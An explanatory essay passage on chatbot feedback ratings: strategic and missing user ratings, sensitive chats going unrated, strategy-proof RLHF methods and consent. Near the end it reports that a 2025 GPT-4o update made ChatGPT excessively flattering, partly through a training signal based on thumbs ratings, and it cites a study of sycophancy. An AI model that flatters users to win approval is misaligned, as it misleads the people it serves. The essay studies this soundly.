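Part of that gap may arise because people press the like button to be obliging when a researcher mentions it. But the group told about listening time, whose instructions did not mention the buttons, also clicked about three fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing. These listeners seem to have already assumed that likes mattered, and to have clicked less once they learned that listening time mattered more.

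The promise of recommendations changed behaviour too. People who expected them clicked like or dislike on 3.6 more songs, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They apparently gave up some enjoyment in the session to give the algorithm more information. Their clicks alone might have suggested that they had stronger opinions or less patience than everyone else.

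Afterwards Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. About 47% clearly described adapting their behaviour to influence later recommendations, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. The 47% is a rough estimate because it averages ten separate sessions in which ChatGPT sorted the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember similar behaviour of their own.

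Their written answers are more convincing than the percentage. One listener hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another person searched for embarrassing subjects only in a private window, to avoid seeing related advertisements later. A third kept several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations. A fourth liked videos they disliked, and even left some playing in an empty room, to be "purposefully unpredictable".

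Users can mislead a service as much by trying to help it as by hiding information from it. The punk fan's thumbs-up was useful evidence about the genre but false evidence about the song. If a new algorithm gets more likes, its users may be happier, or they may be clicking "like" more often to steer it back to what they wanted.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which some chatbot users similarly blamed ChatGPT's flattery on users in general, with one writing that "we all shape the behavior of ChatGPT". This is partly right, but a thumbs-up on ChatGPT affects the person who gives it much less than a like on a music service does. A like can change that person's next song, while a thumbs-up may influence a later model, along with ratings from a great many other people. A purely selfish user would therefore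 have little reason to rate strategically, but the ultimatum players who trained an AI for strangers show that people don't need a selfish reason to try to shape an AI's behavior.

No study appears to have tested whether chatbot users give false ratings to teach the model something. Studies of music listeners and ultimatum game players make it plausible, but in both cases researchers drew participants' attention to the training. Someone annoyed by a wrong answer about train times may click thumbs-down without considering how the rating might train the next model.

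### Who presses the buttons

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the respondents, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated an answer after asking ChatGPT to regenerate it, and 29% had written a comment. The sample was not representative of all ChatGPT users, because the researchers were looking for people who gave feedback, posted the survey on forums for ChatGPT enthusiasts, and asked about feedback when they screened people on Prolific. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men.

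In the survey, daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written comments, though both links were weak. If the same is true of users in general, the ratings over-represent people who are comfortable with the technology.

Among the 152 people who had written comments, the leading motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use and reporting faults. Raising a social or ethical concern came last among the listed motives. Only 11% had ever heard back from OpenAI. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked whether the company had dealt with the reason for their feedback, 29% agreed, 24% disagreed and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed, perhaps because they had no way of knowing.

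Another 78 people explained why they had given no feedback. Of these, 35% hadn't known that they could, 27% lacked time or interest, and 22% were satisfied and saw no need. One person thought feedback would not lead to improvements. Privacy is not among the reported reasons, but it doesn't seem to have been an option. At most, the five people who chose "other" could have had it in mind. The survey also asked about giving feedback in general, so someone who rates chats about recipes but never rates one about their marriage would have counted as giving feedback.

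*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a usability study, shows that feedback buttons give people little information. Two of the four authors work at eBay. The team inspected 40 products with AI features, 32 of which included requests for feedback, and had 24 eBay staff assess some of them. It then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who imagined that an AI feature had given them, for example, a biased or inaccurate answer.

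Some of these users immediately understood that feedback could improve the AI. Others thought it should matter but doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem. Users also disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated one answer or the whole feature. When they imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some looked for a way to report it instead, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore be less reliable for finding dangerous answers than for finding dull ones.

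The products gave users little help with privacy. Frik and colleagues found that some products' mobile versions left out the privacy notice or gave different information from the website. Some forms sent the feedback as soon as a person picked a category, without a chance to confirm. The study's thirteen participants discussed shopping tools, so it can't show how ChatGPT users feel about rating a chat in which they confessed something. But it offers no evidence that people know what information they send when they click to give feedback.

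Users who know that rating an answer may release the conversation for training have a good reason not to rate it. In the privacy calculus, asking a sensitive question may be worth some risk because the answer could be valuable. Once users have the answer, rating it brings them almost nothing, so even a tiny expected loss from exposure is enough to stop them. For example, it could be sensible for a woman to ask ChatGPT about a miscarriage but refuse to rate the reply.

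Unhappy users may also leave before they rate anything. The study of flattery found people who had stopped using AI in emotional contexts altogether. They may have complained on Reddit or to friends, but the company will get no more thumbs-down ratings from them in those contexts.

### An example of missing ratings

Here is an invented example of how feedback data can be affected when users rate sensitive chats less often than ordinary ones. An assistant has 1,000 chats, 800 about ordinary subjects and 200 about sensitive ones. It does well in 80% of the ordinary chats but only 40% of the sensitive ones. Users rate 10% of the ordinary chats and 1% of the sensitive ones, and every rating is honest.

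| | Chats | Good chats | Rated chats | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 640 (80%) | 80 | 64 |
| Sensitive | 200 | 80 (40%) | 2 | 0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 82 | 64.8 (79%) |

The ratings show that 79% of chats are good, but the true figure is 72%. The more serious problem is that sensitive chats make up 20% of the total but only 2 of the 82 ratings (2.4%). A reward model trained on these ratings will learn almost nothing about what people want when they are frightened or ashamed. It may apply what it learned from chats about recipes and spreadsheets, and reward a brisk, cheerful tone in a conversation about a death.

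The company has the chats, so it could sort them by subject and weight the ratings by each subject's real share of chats. This would give the correct estimate, 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. But two ratings are far too few to estimate the 40%. To collect 100 ratings at the same rate, the company would need 10,000 sensitive chats. A large provider has that many on a popular subject, so this part of the problem is fairly easy to solve there.

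Weighting fails if people's decision to rate a chat also depends on how the chat went. Suppose users rate 1.5% of good sensitive chats but only 0.5% of bad ones, perhaps because a bad answer about something shameful makes them want to close the window. If 8,000 of 20,000 sensitive chats are good and 12,000 are bad, the company would receive 120 good ratings and 60 bad ones. It would see 67% approval when the true figure is 40%, and more ratings of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong number. People might equally be more likely to rate a bad answer, which would make approval look too low.

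Paid raters can fill some of the gap in user feedback, since a company can ask them to compare answers to sensitive questions. But they are judging answers to someone else's problem and may not notice what would hurt that person. Neither method reveals the questions that people were too worried to type.

### Training methods that remove the reward for lying

Some researchers have tried to design preference training that still works when raters are dishonest. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them. A training method is *strategy-proof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

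If a company trains a model on the average of users' preferences, one user can change the result by exaggerating. In an invented example, five people rate answers, and the company uses the ratings to estimate each person's preference on length, from negative (prefers short answers) to positive (prefers long ones). Their true values are −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.6, so the company trains the model to be brief. If the fifth person exaggerates and rates as if their value were 10, the average rises to +1 and the model becomes long-winded. If the company had used the median (the middle value), it would have got −1 in both cases, and the exaggeration would have had no effect.

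Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can manipulate two existing methods for combining people's preferences. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, really cares about.

The same paper also proves that removing the incentive to lie can lead to a worse model. In the worst case, any fully strategy-proof method with k raters does k times worse than the best possible model, measured by the raters' average satisfaction. With ten raters, average satisfaction could be a tenth of what the best model would give. The proof draws on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections, which shows that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The other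 voters do badly if that voter has unusual tastes or if both options are poor. This result limits what any strategy-proof method can guarantee, but the usual loss could be much smaller.

Using the median can cause such a loss. Suppose the five true values are −1, −1, −1, 5 and 5. The average is +1.4, so long answers would give the group more satisfaction in total, but the median is −1, so the model gives short answers. The three people who slightly prefer short answers determine the result, even though the other two strongly prefer long ones. The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't account for how strongly people feel, but this also means that it doesn't account for sincere strong feelings.

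The researchers' own method is only approximately strategy-proof. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of uncertainty. It then takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer and picks the model that does best on the most pessimistic estimate within those margins. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons would cut it to a tenth. As raters and comparisons increase, the chosen model approaches the best possible one.

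These guarantees depend on conditions that a chatbot company would struggle to meet:

- A person's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features, such as length and warmth.
- The company must be able to adjust every feature independently, although a warmer answer may also tend to be longer.
- Each rater must compare enough varied pairs for the method to estimate that person's own preferences. Someone who clicks a thumb three times a year provides nowhere near enough.
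- The raters must be representative of the people the model is for.

The theory also assumes that every rater completes a fixed set of comparisons, so it deals with lying but not with people who give no feedback. It may not do much about the ultimatum players either. If they acted on intuition, removing the reward for lying would not change their behaviour, because they weren't calculating a reward. And if they sincerely wanted a fair AI, they weren't lying about what they wanted it to do.

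### Whether telling users less would help

If people behave differently when they know they are training an AI, a company might be tempted not to tell them. The experiments give this reasoning some support. The ultimatum players who didn't know about any training presumably played as they normally would, and one sentence about likes was enough to change how people used a music player.

But users form beliefs about how their feedback is used even when no one explains it to them. Cen's listeners assumed that likes mattered before anyone told them, and about three-quarters of the people in Malki and colleagues' survey had heard of companies training on chats. If a company explained less, its users would rely on their own theories, which vary from person to person and which the company can't see. Their ratings would still be partly strategic, and the company would find that harder to correct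 for.

Secrecy would probably also discourage users from giving feedback. Users who don't know what data a thumbs-up sends may assume the worst and not click it. Others would rate freely, then feel tricked when a journalist explained the policy, and might afterwards rate less often or more guardedly. There is no direct evidence on how large either reaction would be.

Users who don't know what their ratings add to the training data have not given informed consent, and a possible small gain in accuracy is a poor reason to hide this from them. Researchers sometimes mislead volunteers, but usually with an ethics committee's supervision and an explanation afterwards. A company that trains on its customers' chats for years has neither safeguard by default.

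To consent, though, a user only needs to know what a click sends, who may read it, how long the company keeps it and whether it is used to train a model. Cen and colleagues' listeners responded to a different kind of detail, such as how many points a thumbs-up is worth compared with a long conversation. A company could be completely open about the data and still say little about the scoring.

An AI developer could also ask a clearer question when it collects feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Some training methods assume that people prefer the route that earned more points, and others that they prefer the one with better decisions. Teaching people one of these rules brought their choices closer to it, and sometimes changing only the wording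 of the question did too. The researchers conclude that such choices reflect how people are asked as well as what they want.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't specify what the user is rating. A person could honestly give different answers to "Was this useful to you?" and "Should the assistant answer other people like this?" If a company asked the second question explicitly, users who want to teach the assistant could do so directly, and the company would not have to guess which ratings that wish had affected. This would not help with users who don't rate replies because they don't want to share the chat. To get their ratings, the company would have to let them rate a reply without sharing the rest of the conversation.

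### How much this affects the models people use

Nobody outside the companies knows how much strategic or missing ratings have changed any deployed assistant, and the companies may not know either. But user ratings can change how an assistant behaves. Frik and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said one cause was an added training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

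The simplest explanation for that case is that people sincerely liked being agreed with, so their honest ratings helped produce flattery that many of them disliked when they met it everywhere. The case is not evidence that users lied or kept quiet. People who hated the flattery may have contributed by leaving without rating it, but OpenAI's account, as Frik and colleagues report it, does not separate the effect of missing ratings from that of honest ones.

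Ordinary inconsistency may be a bigger problem than either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled opinion on the questions raters answer, and make one up on the spot. In two datasets of ratings, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it didn't simply cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The data can therefore change a lot depending on whose answers a company keeps, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The new verdicts weren't necessarily right, since careful people may also waver over hard cases.

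The effect of any distortion also depends on how much weight user ratings get. Users' rating strategies will affect training less if a company uses thumbs-down only to find faulty answers, and then pays trained raters to compare replacements, than if it rewards the model directly for thumbs-up. The first method will still miss faults in chats that nobody rates. The large providers do not appear to publish how much weight they give user ratings, or how often users rate chats on different subjects.

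A provider could test fairly easily whether fear of exposure keeps users from rating sensitive chats. It could tell a random half of its users that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends only the answer being rated, keep that promise, and tell the other half that it sends the whole conversation. If ratings of sensitive chats rose much more than ratings of ordinary ones in the first half, fear of exposure had been discouraging users from rating them. To find out whether the missing ratings affected the model's quality, the provider would then have to train one model on each half's ratings and compare how well the two handled the conversations people had been reluctant to rate.
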